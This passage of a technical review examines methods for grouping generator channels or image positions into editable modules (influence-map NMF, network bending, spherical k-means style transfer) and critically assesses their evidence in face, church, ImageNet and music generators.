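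The key assumption is that every group has at least one pixel that no other group influences. Besserve and colleagues give the example of an object and a background, where the borders of the image never belong to the object and the centre never belongs to the background. Under these conditions, each group is a module with probability 1. The groups can then be recovered by marking every pixel that each unit influences at all and applying NMF to the resulting binary matrix, which has only one solution apart from the order and scale of the templates.

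NMF can put channels in the wrong group when a group has no private area, meaning no pixel that it alone influences. Suppose an image has three pixels, and face-shape channels influence all three while mouth channels influence only the last two. The maps are then (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the mouth group has no pixel to itself. NMF can fit these maps perfectly by using them as templates, or by using (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), which add up to the face-shape map. When the second pair of templates is scaled to equal length, a face-shape channel has weight 1 on the first and about 1.41 on the second, and the larger weight puts it in the mouth group.

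Real images can break the assumption that each module has a private pixel. Lighting is the worst case, because a module that controls it influences every pixel and leaves no private pixel for any other module. Skin tone and head pose cause a similar problem within a face. Movable objects are also a problem, because the same pixel can belong to the object in one photograph and to the background in another. Aligned portraits come closest to meeting the condition, since the face nearly always covers the centre and rarely reaches the corners.

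The theorem also differs from the working method in its threshold. In a deep generator, most channels probably influence most pixels slightly, so marking every pixel with any influence would fill $S$ with ones. The working method avoids this by setting the threshold at the 75th percentile, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem shows that the clustering would find modules of a certain shape if they existed, but not that trained generators contain them, because the simplified generator has them built in. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, a paper on how to evaluate such interventions, credits this line of work with "some degree of identifiability" without labels, which seems fair.

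Theorists have continued to look for such conditions. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) examines when a decoder recovers the underlying factors of its data, up to natural ambiguities. A related condition is that no factor's set of affected pixels contains another's. With two factors, this means that each has a private pixel, one that only it changes. With three or more, the condition is weaker than requiring private pixels, because two factors may together cover all of a third's pixels even if neither does alone. Lighting violates both this condition and the private-pixel condition.

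### Three clusters in a face generator

The first test used a $\beta$-VAE, a VAE with an adjustable weight on the penalty term of its training objective, trained on celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset. With $K = 3$, Besserve and colleagues got separate templates for the background, face and hair. They gave the algorithm no labels, but they chose $K$ partly because three clusters were easy to interpret. Hybridization with the face cluster put one person's facial features under another person's hair, without visible seams.

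They checked the choice of $K$ by measuring label consistency. They split the influence maps at random into three parts and ran the clustering twice, each time on two of the parts, so that the two runs had one part in common. Because cluster numbers are arbitrary, they matched the clusters between runs in whichever way gave the most agreement, then calculated the share of maps in the common part that had received the same label both times. They repeated the test 20 times.

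Consistency was above 90% with three clusters and dropped considerably with four. NMF was more consistent than k-means. The templates were stable too, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between matching templates from the two runs.

These are good scores, since random labels would agree on little more than a third of a large number of maps, but the test used few maps. The hidden convolutional layers of this VAE have between 16 and 64 channels, so if the test used one layer at a time, the common part held at most about 21 maps, and a single map changing cluster would move the score by about five percentage points or more. Averaging over 20 repetitions reduces the noise from the random division, but all the repetitions use the same few channels of one trained network. Consistency also shows only that the algorithm keeps finding the same groups, whatever they are.

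That limitation appeared in the next generator, DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN with an architecture much like the VAE's. Besserve and colleagues trained it on the same portraits, and three clusters again gave the most stable templates. This time one cluster covered the eyes, mouth and top of the head, another covered the rest of the face, and the third covered the sides of the image, including hair and background. The hybrids still had good visual quality.

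A grouping can be stable and give plausible images without matching any feature that a person would want to control. For example, using the first DCGAN cluster to change the eyes would also change the top of the head. Besserve and colleagues concede that the GAN clusters fit high-level concepts less well than the VAE clusters do. Training may explain some of the difference, because a VAE has to reconstruct particular photographs while a GAN only has to produce convincing ones, but a comparison of one network of each type can't show whether it does.

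### A larger face generator and its FID scores

BEGAN (Boundary Equilibrium GAN) produces sharper faces at a higher resolution. Besserve and colleagues used a pretrained copy. Changing one layer had little visible effect, so they had to replace channels from the same cluster in two successive layers, the fifth and sixth. They attribute the weak effect of changing one layer to BEGAN's greater number of layers.

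Skip connections may be another reason. These are links that carry information around one or more layers, and BEGAN has them. In the theory, a layer is a set of variables through which every path from the latent code to the image has to pass. A convolutional layer with a skip connection around it doesn't meet that definition, because some information from Original 1 can get past the intervention. (*A theory of independent mechanisms for extrapolation in generative models*, a follow-up from 2020, turned from groups within a layer to the layers themselves and found that successive layers of a face generator act as independent mechanisms "to some extent".)

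With three clusters, one module transferred hair clearly from one face to another. The training images were tightly cropped, which left little room for hair and background, and this module covered both. The second module affected the contours of the eyes, mouth and nose, and the third affected the eyelids and the shape of the face. These two groups of features are harder to name than hair, and someone editing the eyes would need both modules.

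Besserve and colleagues measured image quality by computing FID between sets of 10,000 images. They scaled every value so that the FID between real photographs and unedited samples was 1.

| | Real photographs | Unedited samples | Module 0 hybrids | Module 1 hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited samples | 1 | | | |
| Module 0 hybrids | 1.022 | 0.036 | | |
| Module 1 hybrids | 1.143 | 0.093 | 0.096 | |
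| Module 2 hybrids | 1.158 | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.045 |

The hybrids are 2% to 16% further from real photographs than the unedited samples are, and they are close to the unedited samples. Besserve and colleagues take this as evidence that the hybrids look plausible, and it does rule out serious damage on average.

A low FID is much weaker evidence that the groups are modules, because FID also stays low when an intervention changes very little. It would stay low, too, if the intervention copied everything that determines the image, since every hybrid would then be Original 2, an ordinary sample. Module 0 has the lowest scores in the table, which is equally consistent with its being the cleanest module and with its intervention having the weakest effect. To test control, one would need to report the size of the change in the intended region alongside the FID, and compare that change with the effect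 of random groups with the same number of channels.

The FID between the hybrids of modules 1 and 2, at the bottom right of the table, is 0.045. If the two modules distorted the images in unrelated ways, it would be roughly the sum of their separate distances from unedited samples, about 0.19, because the first term of FID is a squared distance. Most of the difference between these hybrids and ordinary samples therefore seems to be common to both sets, which would fit a general side effect of overwriting channels better than separate changes to two parts of the face. Using the same latent codes for both sets would also lower the FID somewhat.

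### Koalas, teddy bears and classifiers

The largest generator in the study was BigGAN, which produces 256×256 images of the object classes in ImageNet. The user supplies a class along with the latent code. The network has 12 blocks of four convolutional layers each. Every block receives the code and the class label directly and has a skip connection around it. As with BEGAN, changing two successive layers inside a block worked better than changing one. Besserve and colleagues again used three NMF clusters and made hybrids between different classes.

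Some hybrids of a cock and an ostrich kept nearly the same bird but changed the background. One module in the fifth block instead produced a bird that mixed both shapes. Hybrids of koalas and teddy bears varied more. One was a teddy bear in a tree, and another had a teddy bear's texture and a koala's colour, in front of a plain indoor background with a wooden texture.

These pictures are striking because the method had no labels for "background" or "texture" and the generator had no further training. However, they show less control than the face results. The effect depends on the block, the module and the pair of images, so a cluster that seems to change the background in one pair may do something else in another. People also named the changes only after seeing them. ImageNet objects vary in position and size, so these images are a poor fit for the assumption that each cluster changes its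 own area of the image.

Besserve and colleagues then used the koala–teddy hybrids to test four trained image classifiers, reasoning that a good classifier should recognise a teddy bear even in a koala's usual surroundings. For each classifier, they recorded how often it recognised whichever original class, koala or teddy bear, it recognised most. This rate tended to be higher when the intervention was in a later block. But where rates were high in the blocks nearest the output, the study also measured only small pixel differences between the hybrids and the originals, so the classifiers had an easy task. The FID results have the same weakness.

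The classifiers differed most at blocks 5 and 6, where Inception-ResNet did best. The ranking was different on three randomly chosen hybrids, which Besserve and colleagues describe as roughly a teddy bear in a koala's setting. NASNet labeled two of them "teddy", Inception-ResNet and Inception v3 one each, and ResNet-50 none. On this basis, the researchers call NASNet more robust.

Three images are too few to rank the classifiers. The larger comparison's score counts the better recognised of the two classes, so a classifier that consistently answered "koala" because of the trees could do well. The only correct labels for the hybrids are the experimenters' judgements of what they show. A classifier may get one wrong because it relies on the background, or because the intervention has made a teddy bear look partly like a koala.

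Besserve and colleagues also measured the entropy of ResNet-50's output, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes and low when it concentrates it on a few. For koala–teddy hybrids from the sixth block, the module that gave the poorest images also gave the highest entropy. For cock–ostrich hybrids, the highest entropy came from the module that had mixed the two birds' shapes. Entropy is therefore a quick way to flag groups of channels whose replacement produces a muddled image. Entropy was much lower for koala–teddy hybrids from the fourth block, which rendered the object's texture well. Besserve and colleagues concluded that the classifier relied heavily on texture, so a hybrid with convincing fur and the wrong shape could still get a low entropy.

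## Channels grouped by where they are active

Making an influence map takes many edited images for every channel. Comparing activation maps takes much less computation, because the generator computes all of them each time it makes a sample. Broad, Leymarie and Grierson (2021) grouped channels by their activation maps in *Network Bending* so that artists could steer a generator with a few dozen groups instead of thousands of channels. Network bending is their name for inserting filters, much like those in image-editing software, between the layers of a trained network.

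Besserve and colleagues wanted hybrids that the generator could have produced anyway. Network bending has nearly the opposite goal of getting a model to produce things unlike its training data. Broad, Berns and colleagues (2021) call this goal active divergence in their survey, *Active Divergence with Generative Deep Learning*. In *Expanding the Generative Space*, Broad (2024) traces the idea to his PhD supervisor, Grierson, who wanted to put his hand in the model, "squeeze it, and see what pops out the other side".

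An artist may therefore welcome a result that fails every test for a controllable feature. The clustering, however, was there for the sake of control. Broad and colleagues hoped that each group would correspond to one meaningful aspect of the image. In early experiments, Broad had found that changing a single channel rarely did anything meaningful, but that changing a random subset of a layer's channels sometimes had a strong effect on what the image showed. He took this as a reason to look for groups systematically. (Wu and colleagues did find single channels for smiles and lipstick in the same model, StyleGAN2, but they had to search thousands of channels for them.)

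### A descriptor learned by a classifier

The simplest descriptor would be the activation map itself, written out as a list of numbers, but Euclidean distance between such lists ignores which cells are neighbours. If two maps each have a single active cell of value 1, in different positions, the squared distance between them is 2 whether those cells are side by side or in opposite corners. The lists can also be very long, with about a million numbers per map in StyleGAN2's last layers, and k-means works poorly with so many dimensions.

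Broad and colleagues instead used metric learning, which trains a network so that distances between its outputs reflect how similar its inputs are. They repeated the following steps for each layer of the generator.

1. Generate 1,000 images and save the activation map of every channel.
2. Train a small convolutional network to tell which channel a map came from. For a layer with 512 channels, this means 512,000 training maps and 512 possible answers.
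3. Force the information through a bottleneck. The network first reduces each map to 800 numbers, then to only 10, and computes its answer from those 10.
4. After training, discard the part that computes the answer and keep the 10 numbers as the descriptor.

Let $v$ be the 10 numbers that the network computes from a map $X$. The classifier's probability that $X$ came from channel $f$ is

$$p(f \mid X) = \frac{\exp(w_f \cdot v + b_f)}{\sum_g \exp(w_g \cdot v + b_g)},$$

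where the sum runs over all channels in the layer, and $w_f$ and $b_f$ are learned weights. Training raises the probability of the correct channel.

The classifier's mistakes are more useful than its correct answers, since the experimenter already knows which channel each map came from. Suppose two channels are both active around the eyes and produce identical maps. The network then computes the same descriptor $v$ for both, and the best it can do is give each channel a probability of one half. If the maps are very similar but not identical, their descriptors will usually be close together, and the classifier will often confuse the channels. A channel that is active around the hair is easy to tell apart from both, so its descriptor can lie far away. Broad and colleagues expected the bottleneck to make the classifier less accurate, and wanted it to, because this would push the descriptors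 of channels with similar spatial patterns together.

The bottleneck does not guarantee that, though. Ten numbers that can each be −1 or 1 have 1,024 combinations, enough to give each of 512 channels its own, and the formula above could then distinguish them all. Training also favors separating channels wherever possible. If two channels both draw eyes but always differ in some small way, such as a faint glow in one corner, training tends to move their descriptors apart. How much the classifier confuses channels depends on the maps and on how small the network is. Broad and colleagues don't report their classifiers' accuracy, so it is hard to know how much the descriptors reflect similarity between channels and how much they reflect small differences that identify them.

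### From 5,056 channels to 68 groups

The last step is k-means in its standard form, Lloyd's method, with randomly chosen items as the starting centres (Forgy initialization).

Broad and colleagues describe two ways to run it in the conference paper that preceded the journal article. One clusters the descriptors from a single sample, which suits an artist who wants to edit one particular portrait. The other first averages each channel's descriptor over 1,000 random samples, which gives one set of groups for the whole generator:

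$$\bar v_f = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{n=1}^{1000} v_{n,f}.$$

Averaging maps blurs anything that moves from image to image, so averaging descriptors may lose less. A convolutional network can respond to a pattern, such as a thin vertical line, in many positions, so its 10 numbers can in principle stay similar when the line moves. The groups may therefore reflect what kind of pattern a channel produces as well as where it produces it.

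For the face generator, Broad and colleagues used five clusters in each of the first eight layers, four in each of the next four, and three in each of the last four. This divides 5,056 channels into 68 groups, with an average of about 100 channels per group in the early layers and about 11 in the last layers. Broad and colleagues chose the numbers of clusters in advance and report no test of whether another run or a different number of clusters would produce similar groups. Five clusters are also few for a face, because if one controls the eyes and another the nose, only three remain for everything else the layer does.

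### Filters inside the network

A bending filter treats each activation map as a small greyscale image with values from about −1 to 1. It changes the maps of the chosen channels before the next layer receives them. The table shows what the four numerical filters do to the values 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5.

| Filter | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | $x \to 0$ | 0, 0, 0 |
| Multiplication, here by 5 | $x \to 5x$ | 4.5, 1, −2.5 |
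| Inversion | $x \to 1 - x$ | 0.1, 0.8, 1.5 |
| Threshold, here at 0.5 | $x \to 1$ if $x \geq 0.5$, otherwise 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

Geometric filters reflect, shift, rotate, enlarge or shrink the map. Two morphological filters change the outlines of bright areas. Dilation replaces each cell with the highest value within a given radius, so bright areas grow. Erosion uses the lowest value, so bright areas shrink.

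The user writes a list of changes, specifying the layer, the filter, its settings and the channels for each one. The channels can be a cluster, all the channels in the layer or a random share of the layer's channels. Several filters can act in different layers during the same run.

### What the clusters did to faces

Broad and colleagues illustrate the clusters with seven edits of one generated face.

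| Layer | Grid | Change to one cluster | Effect on the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8×8 | Multiply by −1 | Facial features disappear |
| 3 | 16×16 | Multiply by 5 | Layout of the face is deformed |
| 6 | 32×32 | Ablate | Eyes disappear |
| 6 | 32×32 | Dilate, radius 2 | Nose grows |
| 9 | 128×128 | Multiply by 5 | Textures and edges are distorted |
| 10 | 128×128 | Multiply by −1 | Highlights on the face are inverted |
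| 15 | 1024×1024 | Multiply by 0.1 | Colours fade |

Across the layers, the effects go from the layout of the whole face, through its parts, to texture and colour. GAN Dissection found much the same order using labels, which suggests that the clusters follow real differences between layers. This is weaker evidence for differences between clusters in the same layer, because multiplying any large group of channels in layer 15 by 0.1 might fade the colours.

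The two results from layer 6 are the most interesting for control because two clusters in the same layer affected two different, nameable parts. The nose edit also shows that a filter can enlarge a part, which ablation can't do. Each cell of a 32×32 grid covers 32×32 pixels of the final image, so dilating by two cells extends the bright areas by roughly 64 pixels in each direction. The later layers turned the result into a larger nose.

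When an eye cluster in layer 5 is turned off, the generator fills the gap with skin. For the video artwork *Disembodied gaze*, Broad did the reverse and ablated every other cluster in that layer. The eyes remained intact, surrounded by a texture resembling hair and skin. Within this layer, the cluster is therefore needed for the eyes and nearly enough to draw them. The two edits together are better evidence of this than either alone. The video also moves through many different faces, so the effect does not depend on one lucky sample.

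### The church behind the trees

Broad and colleagues also clustered a generator trained on LSUN photographs of churches. In one image, trees hide much of the building. Ablating a cluster in layer 3 removed only a small piece of roof behind the foliage. Multiplying the same cluster by 5 removed the trees, revealed the church and gave it gabled roof sections on both sides.

They conclude that, because the network is highly redundant, ablation alone can't show what a group of channels does and other interventions are needed too. The general point is sound, since other channels may compensate when one group is turned off.

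This example is weaker evidence for redundancy. The trees would remain after ablation if the cluster drew them and other channels could replace it, but also if the cluster had nothing to do with trees. To tell these cases apart, one could ablate several clusters together and see whether the trees disappear only when all of them are off. Ablation can remove trees when it targets the right channels, as Bau and colleagues showed with tree units in another church generator.

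The two interventions also differ in size. Multiplying a value $x$ by $p$ changes it by

$$px - x = (p-1)x.$$

Ablation ($p = 0$) changes each value $x$ by $-x$, while multiplication by 5 changes it by $4x$, which is four times as large and in the opposite direction. Multiplication by 2 would be a fairer comparison with ablation because it changes each value by $x$. If that also had little effect, the contrast between the two pictures might only be due to the strength of multiplying by 5.

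The two pictures suggest another explanation, that the cluster may help to draw buildings. Ablation removed a bit of roof, and amplification added roofs. A much stronger signal for a building could also displace the trees. If so, ablation did give a faint hint of the cluster's function. One image isn't enough to confirm this, but channels that drew trees should have produced more foliage when amplified, not less.

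An extreme multiplier can show that the channels are able to affect the trees, but not that they do so in ordinary images. Values five times larger than usual may fall far outside the range the later layers learned to process in training, so the result may reflect how those layers handle unfamiliar values more than the cluster's usual role. Testing several multipliers between 0 and 5 would help, because an effect that grows steadily from multipliers near 1 is more likely to reflect normal function than one that appears suddenly at 4. Hybridizing with an image of a church without trees would be another check, because it keeps the cluster's values within their usual range.

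### Clusters in a music generator

For the journal article, Broad and colleagues applied the same clustering method to sound. They trained a VAE on spectrograms from 3,461 music tracks of various genres. A spectrogram is an image of sound that shows time on one axis, frequency on the other and loudness as brightness. Because the VAE has an encoder, a musician can also pass an existing recording through the model and bend it while the decoder reconstructs it.

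The decoder has five layers, and the last produces the spectrogram. The other four have 512, 256, 128 and 64 channels, which Broad and colleagues divided into 5, 5, 4 and 4 clusters respectively, for a total of 18 clusters across 960 channels.

Two of the clusters were tested on a clip outside the training set. The first-layer cluster affected transients, the short bursts of sound at the start of a note or drum hit. Ablating the cluster removed the transients, and multiplying it by 2 made them stronger. The third-layer cluster affected low and middle frequencies. Eroding its maps weakened those frequencies, and dilating the maps strengthened them.

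These results are easier to interpret than those for the church. Ablation and multiplication by 2 change each value by equal amounts in opposite directions, and here they had opposite effects on the same property, as a usable control should. Neither setting is extreme. The transient cluster also fits the idea that the descriptor captures patterns. Low frequencies always occupy the same rows of a spectrogram, but transients appear as narrow vertical strokes that can occur at any moment, so a channel that produces them has no fixed place in time.

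The evidence still comes from one clip and is mostly visual. Broad later reported that a bug in converting the spectrograms back into audio had made the generated samples very noisy, so the clusters' effects are easier to see than to hear. Rotation and geometric scaling were not as useful for audio as they were for images. Rotating a map mixes time and frequency, which have no natural common scale.

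### What nobody compared

In their conference paper, Broad and colleagues support their clusters with selected pictures, the seven edits of a face and the church. They also clustered the channels of a cat generator but show no results for it. They report no user study, no comparison with random groups of the same size, and no locality score, which would measure how much of the change falls in the intended region.

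Impressive examples are easy to find when there are many combinations of cluster and filter to choose from. The face generator has 68 clusters, and the framework offers 11 basic filters, counting the two reflections separately. That gives 748 combinations, even before choosing a multiplier, angle or radius. If only one in fifty gave a clean, nameable effect on a given face, there would still be about 15 to show. A fair estimate of control would cover all the clusters, including those that did nothing or ruined the image.

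The lack of a comparison with random groups matters even more, because random groups can also have recognisable effects, as Broad's early experiments showed. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the clustering contributed. It probably did matter for the eye cluster, since manipulating 100 random channels seems unlikely to remove the eyes and leave the rest of the face intact. But random groups could well produce similar changes in overall texture and colour.

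Later versions did not fill these gaps. The journal article added the music generator and repeated that Broad and colleagues would need an interface and user studies to show they had balanced control with surprise. The chapter on network bending in Broad's thesis presents the same examples, again without a score or a random control. It also describes the need for a separate classifier for every layer as a practical limitation, since the face generator required 16.

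Artists used randomly chosen channels at least as readily as clusters. The journal article illustrates three artworks, and only *Disembodied gaze* relies on clusters. For the cover art of a series of singles by the band 0171, Broad applied filters to random channels, generated large batches of images and let the band choose from the best. This process works even if a group of channels has no meaning, because people select the images afterwards.

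### Descendants without the clusters

Other researchers adopted the filters but mostly did not use the clustering. In *Network Bending Neural Vocoders*, McCallum and Yee-King (2020) bent a model that gives one sound the timbre of another. They trained it on about 12 minutes of Whitney Houston singing unaccompanied. Its layers hold sequences over time rather than image-like grids. The composer chooses only what proportion of the units to change, and the program picks the units at random.

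Ablating a random 82% of the units in one layer added a vibrato, and the effect grew with the number of units ablated. So even a random selection can produce an effect that people can name and adjust. McCallum and Yee-King still called their selection "fairly blunt" and suggested clustering as an improvement.

In *Hacking Generative Models with Differentiable Network Bending*, Aldegheri, Rogalska and colleagues (2023) replaced the fixed filter with a small trainable network. They inserted it into a GAN that generates images of butterflies and trained it for about three minutes to make the images match a text prompt. The small network acts on all the channels of a layer at once, and the prompt serves as the label for the result. They describe the control as very coarse. They printed the first 16 outputs for each of several prompts without selection, which shows more accurately what a user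 can expect than chosen examples would.

*Network Bending of Diffusion Models for Audio-Visual Generation* (Dzwonczyk, Cella and Ban, 2024) applied filters to a whole layer of Stable Diffusion, to one dimension of it or to a random selection. For a picture of a floating orb, adding a constant to a random 5% of the features changed only the background colour. One might credit such a localised effect to a good cluster, so tests of clusters need a random selection as a comparison. For a picture of a landscape, adding a larger constant to 5% of the features changed the scene much more, so one good picture is not enough to show that a group of features controls an effect. The paper left user studies and numerical measures to future work.

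In *Explainability-in-Action*, Abuzuraiq and Pasquier (2025) built bending into ComfyUI, a program for assembling image-generation pipelines from blocks. Users pick the layers by hand from a diagram of the model. Abuzuraiq and Pasquier argue that bending doesn't have to involve extracting meaningful features, partly because the internal spaces of large text-to-image models already seem rich in meaning. They expect artists to learn what each part does by trying it, but report no study testing this.

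Clustering would also be harder in a diffusion model, because a channel's descriptor may change from one denoising step to the next. Either the classifier would have to work across all steps, or each stage would need its own groups.

*AttentionBender* (Cole and Grierson, 2026) is the most systematic exploration so far. It bends the cross-attention maps in a video diffusion transformer. These maps record how strongly each position in the video draws on each word of the prompt. In a video of a white horse in a field, the map for "horse" is brightest where the horse will appear. Users can rotate, shift, scale, blur or sharpen the maps for chosen words, layers and denoising steps. The maps are therefore already labelled by the words of the prompt, whereas clustering is meant to work without labels.

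Cole and Grierson compared more than 4,500 videos with unedited versions. Targeted changes often caused distortions throughout the picture. *Real-Time AttentionBender* (2026) makes such experiments interactive, but offers early impressions rather than measurements. Cole and Grierson's result does not test channel clusters directly, since attention maps are a different part of the network. But each map was already linked to a word, so a poor grouping of channels can't explain why the changes spread.

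## Image positions grouped by their channel values

The clustering methods described so far group channels. Collins and colleagues instead clustered image positions, then looked for the channels that affect each region. They used the result to copy parts between generated images, such as a mouth from one face to another.

The experiments mainly used StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2. One model was trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 face photographs, and another on about three million LSUN photographs of bedrooms.

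### A pile of patches

For each generator, Collins and colleagues made 200 random images and saved the activations. At a layer with a 32×32 grid, this gives 204,800 vectors, each describing one patch of one image. The clustering algorithm runs on all the vectors together, with no information about which image or position each came from.

Because the clustering leaves out location, the left and right eye can join the same cluster, and a bed can join the bed cluster wherever it stands in the room. Unlike influence maps, the method therefore doesn't depend on aligned pictures. In the first 32×32 layer, the clusters matched eyes, noses and mouths in the face generator, and beds, pillows and windows in the bedroom generator.

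### Why cosine similarity suits these vectors

The algorithm was spherical k-means, a version of k-means that compares only the directions of vectors. Its usual application is sorting texts. Hornik, Feinerer and colleagues (2012), in *Spherical k-Means Clustering*, explain that Euclidean distance gives long documents too much weight when each document is a list of word frequencies. Two articles on the same topic use words in similar proportions, even if one is ten times as long. They therefore measure the difference between a vector $x$ and a cluster centre $p$ by

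$$d(x,p) = 1 - \cos(x,p) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot p}{\|x\|\,\|p\|}.$$

In a generator, the overall strength of the activations corresponds to document length. In an invented example with three channels, a strongly activated eye has the values (6, 3, 0), a faint eye has (2, 1, 0), and a faint patch of skin has (0, 1, 2). The faint eye's squared Euclidean distance is 20 to the strong eye but only 8 to the skin, so ordinary k-means would tend to group the two faint positions together. The cosine dissimilarity is 0 between the two eyes and 0.8 between the faint eye and the skin.

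The algorithm alternates between assignment and update steps as ordinary k-means does, but it computes the centres differently. It scales the vectors in each group to length 1, adds them up and uses the direction of the sum as the new centre. This is the best choice because, for $n$ vectors $\tilde{x}_i$ and a centre $p$, all of length 1, the total dissimilarity is

$$\sum_i (1 - \tilde{x}_i \cdot p) = n - s \cdot p, \qquad s = \sum_i \tilde{x}_i,$$

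and $s \cdot p$ is largest when $p$ points in the same direction as $s$. As Hornik and colleagues warn, this version of k-means can also stop short of the best grouping.

Ignoring length also has a drawback. Collins and colleagues first shifted and scaled each channel to have mean 0 and variance 1, so a position where every channel is near its average has a very short vector. The direction of that vector may be mostly noise, yet the position counts as much as any other. Cosine similarity may not be essential. Pakhomov, Hira and colleagues (2021), in *Segmentation in Style*, applied ordinary k-means to positions in StyleGAN2 and also found parts of faces. Neither group compared the two distances on the same layer.

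### The contribution matrix

The clusters divide the image but don't yet say anything about channels. Collins and colleagues linked the two with the contribution matrix $M$, which appeared earlier in the toy example. Because every standardized channel has an average squared activation of 1, an entry of $M$ is simply a share:

$$M_{k,c} = \frac{\text{squared activation of channel } c \text{ inside region } k}{\text{squared activation of channel } c \text{ everywhere}}.$$

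Each position belongs to one region, so a channel's shares over all the regions add up to 1. If a channel has a share of 0.8 for the eyes, 80% of its squared activation falls on positions in the eye cluster. One can compute $M$ for every layer from a single clustering by resizing the cluster masks to fit each layer's grid.

*StyleFusion* (Kafri, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021) interprets a value of 1 as a channel whose influence lies wholly inside the region, 0.5 as equal influence inside and outside, and 0 as no influence inside. $M$ measures activation rather than the effect on the pixels, so "influence" is a convenient shorthand. Squaring also makes unusually low values count as much as unusually high ones.

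The size of the region also matters. A channel that is equally active everywhere gets a share equal to the fraction of the grid that the region covers. If the eyes cover 3% of the grid and the background covers 30%, the channel scores 0.03 for the eyes and 0.3 for the background. A fixed cut-off is therefore much stricter for small regions than for large ones.

### Copying part of a style

Like StyleGAN2, StyleGAN has a style parameter for each channel (Collins and colleagues call it a style coefficient). To transfer a part from a reference image $R$ to a target image $S$, Collins and colleagues moved some of the target's style parameters towards those of the reference:

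$$\sigma_c^G = \sigma_c^S + q_c\,(\sigma_c^R - \sigma_c^S).$$

Here $\sigma_c^G$ is the new style parameter of channel $c$, and $q_c$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $q_c = 0$ the target keeps its own value, and with $q_c = 1$ it takes the reference's value. Setting every $q_c$ to the same intermediate number blends the two whole images.

This formula doesn't refer to position, so the intervention rescales entire maps. The edit stays local only if the chosen channels act mainly on the intended part. The two images don't have to line up, because no pixels or activations move from one to the other.

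### Choosing the channels

The simplest rule makes $q_c$ proportional to the channel's share, with a maximum of 1:

$$q_c = \min(1, \lambda M_{k,c}).$$

Every channel with some activity in the region then changes a little. Collins and colleagues preferred a greedy rule that sets $q_c = 1$ for one channel at a time, in descending order of $M_{k,c}$. Each chosen channel adds $1 - M_{k,c}$, the share of its activity outside the region, to a total that may not exceed $\epsilon$. The rule excludes channels whose $M_{k,c}$ is at or below a threshold.

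As an optimization problem over all the channels, the rule corresponds to

$$\max_q \sum_c q_c\,[M_{k,c} - \rho(1 - M_{k,c})] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_c q_c(1 - M_{k,c}) \le \epsilon, \quad 0 \le q_c \le 1.$$

The expression in square brackets is the benefit of choosing a channel. It is positive when $M_{k,c}$ exceeds the threshold $\rho/(1+\rho)$. Collins and colleagues set this threshold to 0.1, which makes $\rho = 1/9$.

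The published formula has "arg min" where it should have "arg max". This must be a mistake, because the procedure in the text favours channels with high $M$, and minimizing would favour those with low $M$.

| Channel | $M$ | Cost | Benefit | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.78 | Chosen, total cost 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.56 | Chosen, total cost 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.22 | Rejected, total cost would be 1.3 |
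| 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.06 | Rejected, below the threshold |

The greedy rule copies the style parameters of channels 1 and 2 from the reference image. Taken literally, the published formula would choose only channel 4, which has a cost of 0.95, within the budget, and is the only channel with a negative benefit.

Sorting by $M$ is the right order because the benefit per unit of budget, $M/(1-M) - \rho$, rises with $M$. The all-or-nothing rule leaves a budget of 0.4 unused, which an exact solution could use to move channel 3 part of the way, with $q_3 = 0.4/0.7 \approx 0.57$.

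The proportional rule does worse than the greedy rule on the same numbers. With $\lambda = 1$, its total of $q_c M_{k,c}$, a rough measure of the change inside the region, is 1.09, and the matching total outside is 0.66. The greedy rule's totals are 1.4 inside and 0.6 outside.

In their experiments, Collins and colleagues tuned the budget between 20 and 100. If every chosen channel had a share of 0.3, those budgets would allow 28 and 142 channels respectively, so an edit can easily involve dozens. The best budget depended mostly on the target image and the part being edited, and hardly at all on the reference image.

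### How local the edits were

To see where the edits took effect, Collins and colleagues compared 50,000 generated faces with their edited versions. They computed the squared colour difference at every pixel in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see, and averaged the results into one map for each part. Edits to the eyes and the mouth were very localized, but editing the nose also changed the rest of the face slightly.

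The generator appears to have learned correlations between the nose and other features. Bedroom edits had similar side effects, and one edit to a bed also changed the picture on the wall. The method could still transfer a bed's style between rooms seen from very different viewpoints, though windows didn't always resemble those in the reference.

A further test compared the average squared change inside the target region with the change outside it. For the same change inside, the greedy rule produced less change outside than the proportional rule, for both faces and bedrooms. However, the masks that defined "inside" came from the method's own clusters. If the cluster labeled "nose" also covers part of the cheeks, a change there counts as inside the target region.

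The masks come from activations and the outcome from pixels, so the test does show that channels active in a region tend to change the pixels there. It also compares two selection rules fairly, since both are tested on the same masks, but it can't measure how well an edit stays within a nose as a person would outline it. The averaged maps don't depend on any mask, so they are better evidence of that. Neither test included randomly chosen channels as a comparison.

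### Realism and the rival method

Editing raised the FID from 4.4 to 5.4 for faces and from 2.8 to 4.5 for bedrooms. Collins and colleagues conclude that the edited images don't differ significantly from ordinary StyleGAN output, but they report no statistical test, and the score for bedrooms rose by about 60%.

Feature blending, the copy-and-paste method, also scored 5.4 on faces, even though the noses fit badly. It copies the activations at chosen positions from the reference image into the target. It did not work at all on the bedrooms, because the beds and windows in two rooms don't line up.

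### The decisions people made

Collins and colleagues call their method free of external supervision, meaning that it needs no segmentation network or labelled data. People still chose the layer and K by eye, keeping the combination whose clusters looked most like objects. (A later section covers how to choose K in general.) They then named each cluster after viewing its masks on five to ten images, and merged the masks when several clusters covered the part of interest.

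This selection makes the clusters appear to match objects somewhat better than they would with a layer and K fixed in advance. It is done only once per generator, so it takes far less effort than labelling images. Tuning the budget takes more effort because the budget can differ from one target image to the next.

Later versions of the clustering still included a human step. Kafri and colleagues enlarged the activations of all 6,048 StyleGAN2 channels to the same grid, combined them, and grouped the image positions with Ward's hierarchical clustering. This method starts with every position in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the total squared distance from the group means. They then reviewed and named the clusters and merged those that belonged to the same part, which took several minutes for each kind of image.

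### A check against masks drawn by people

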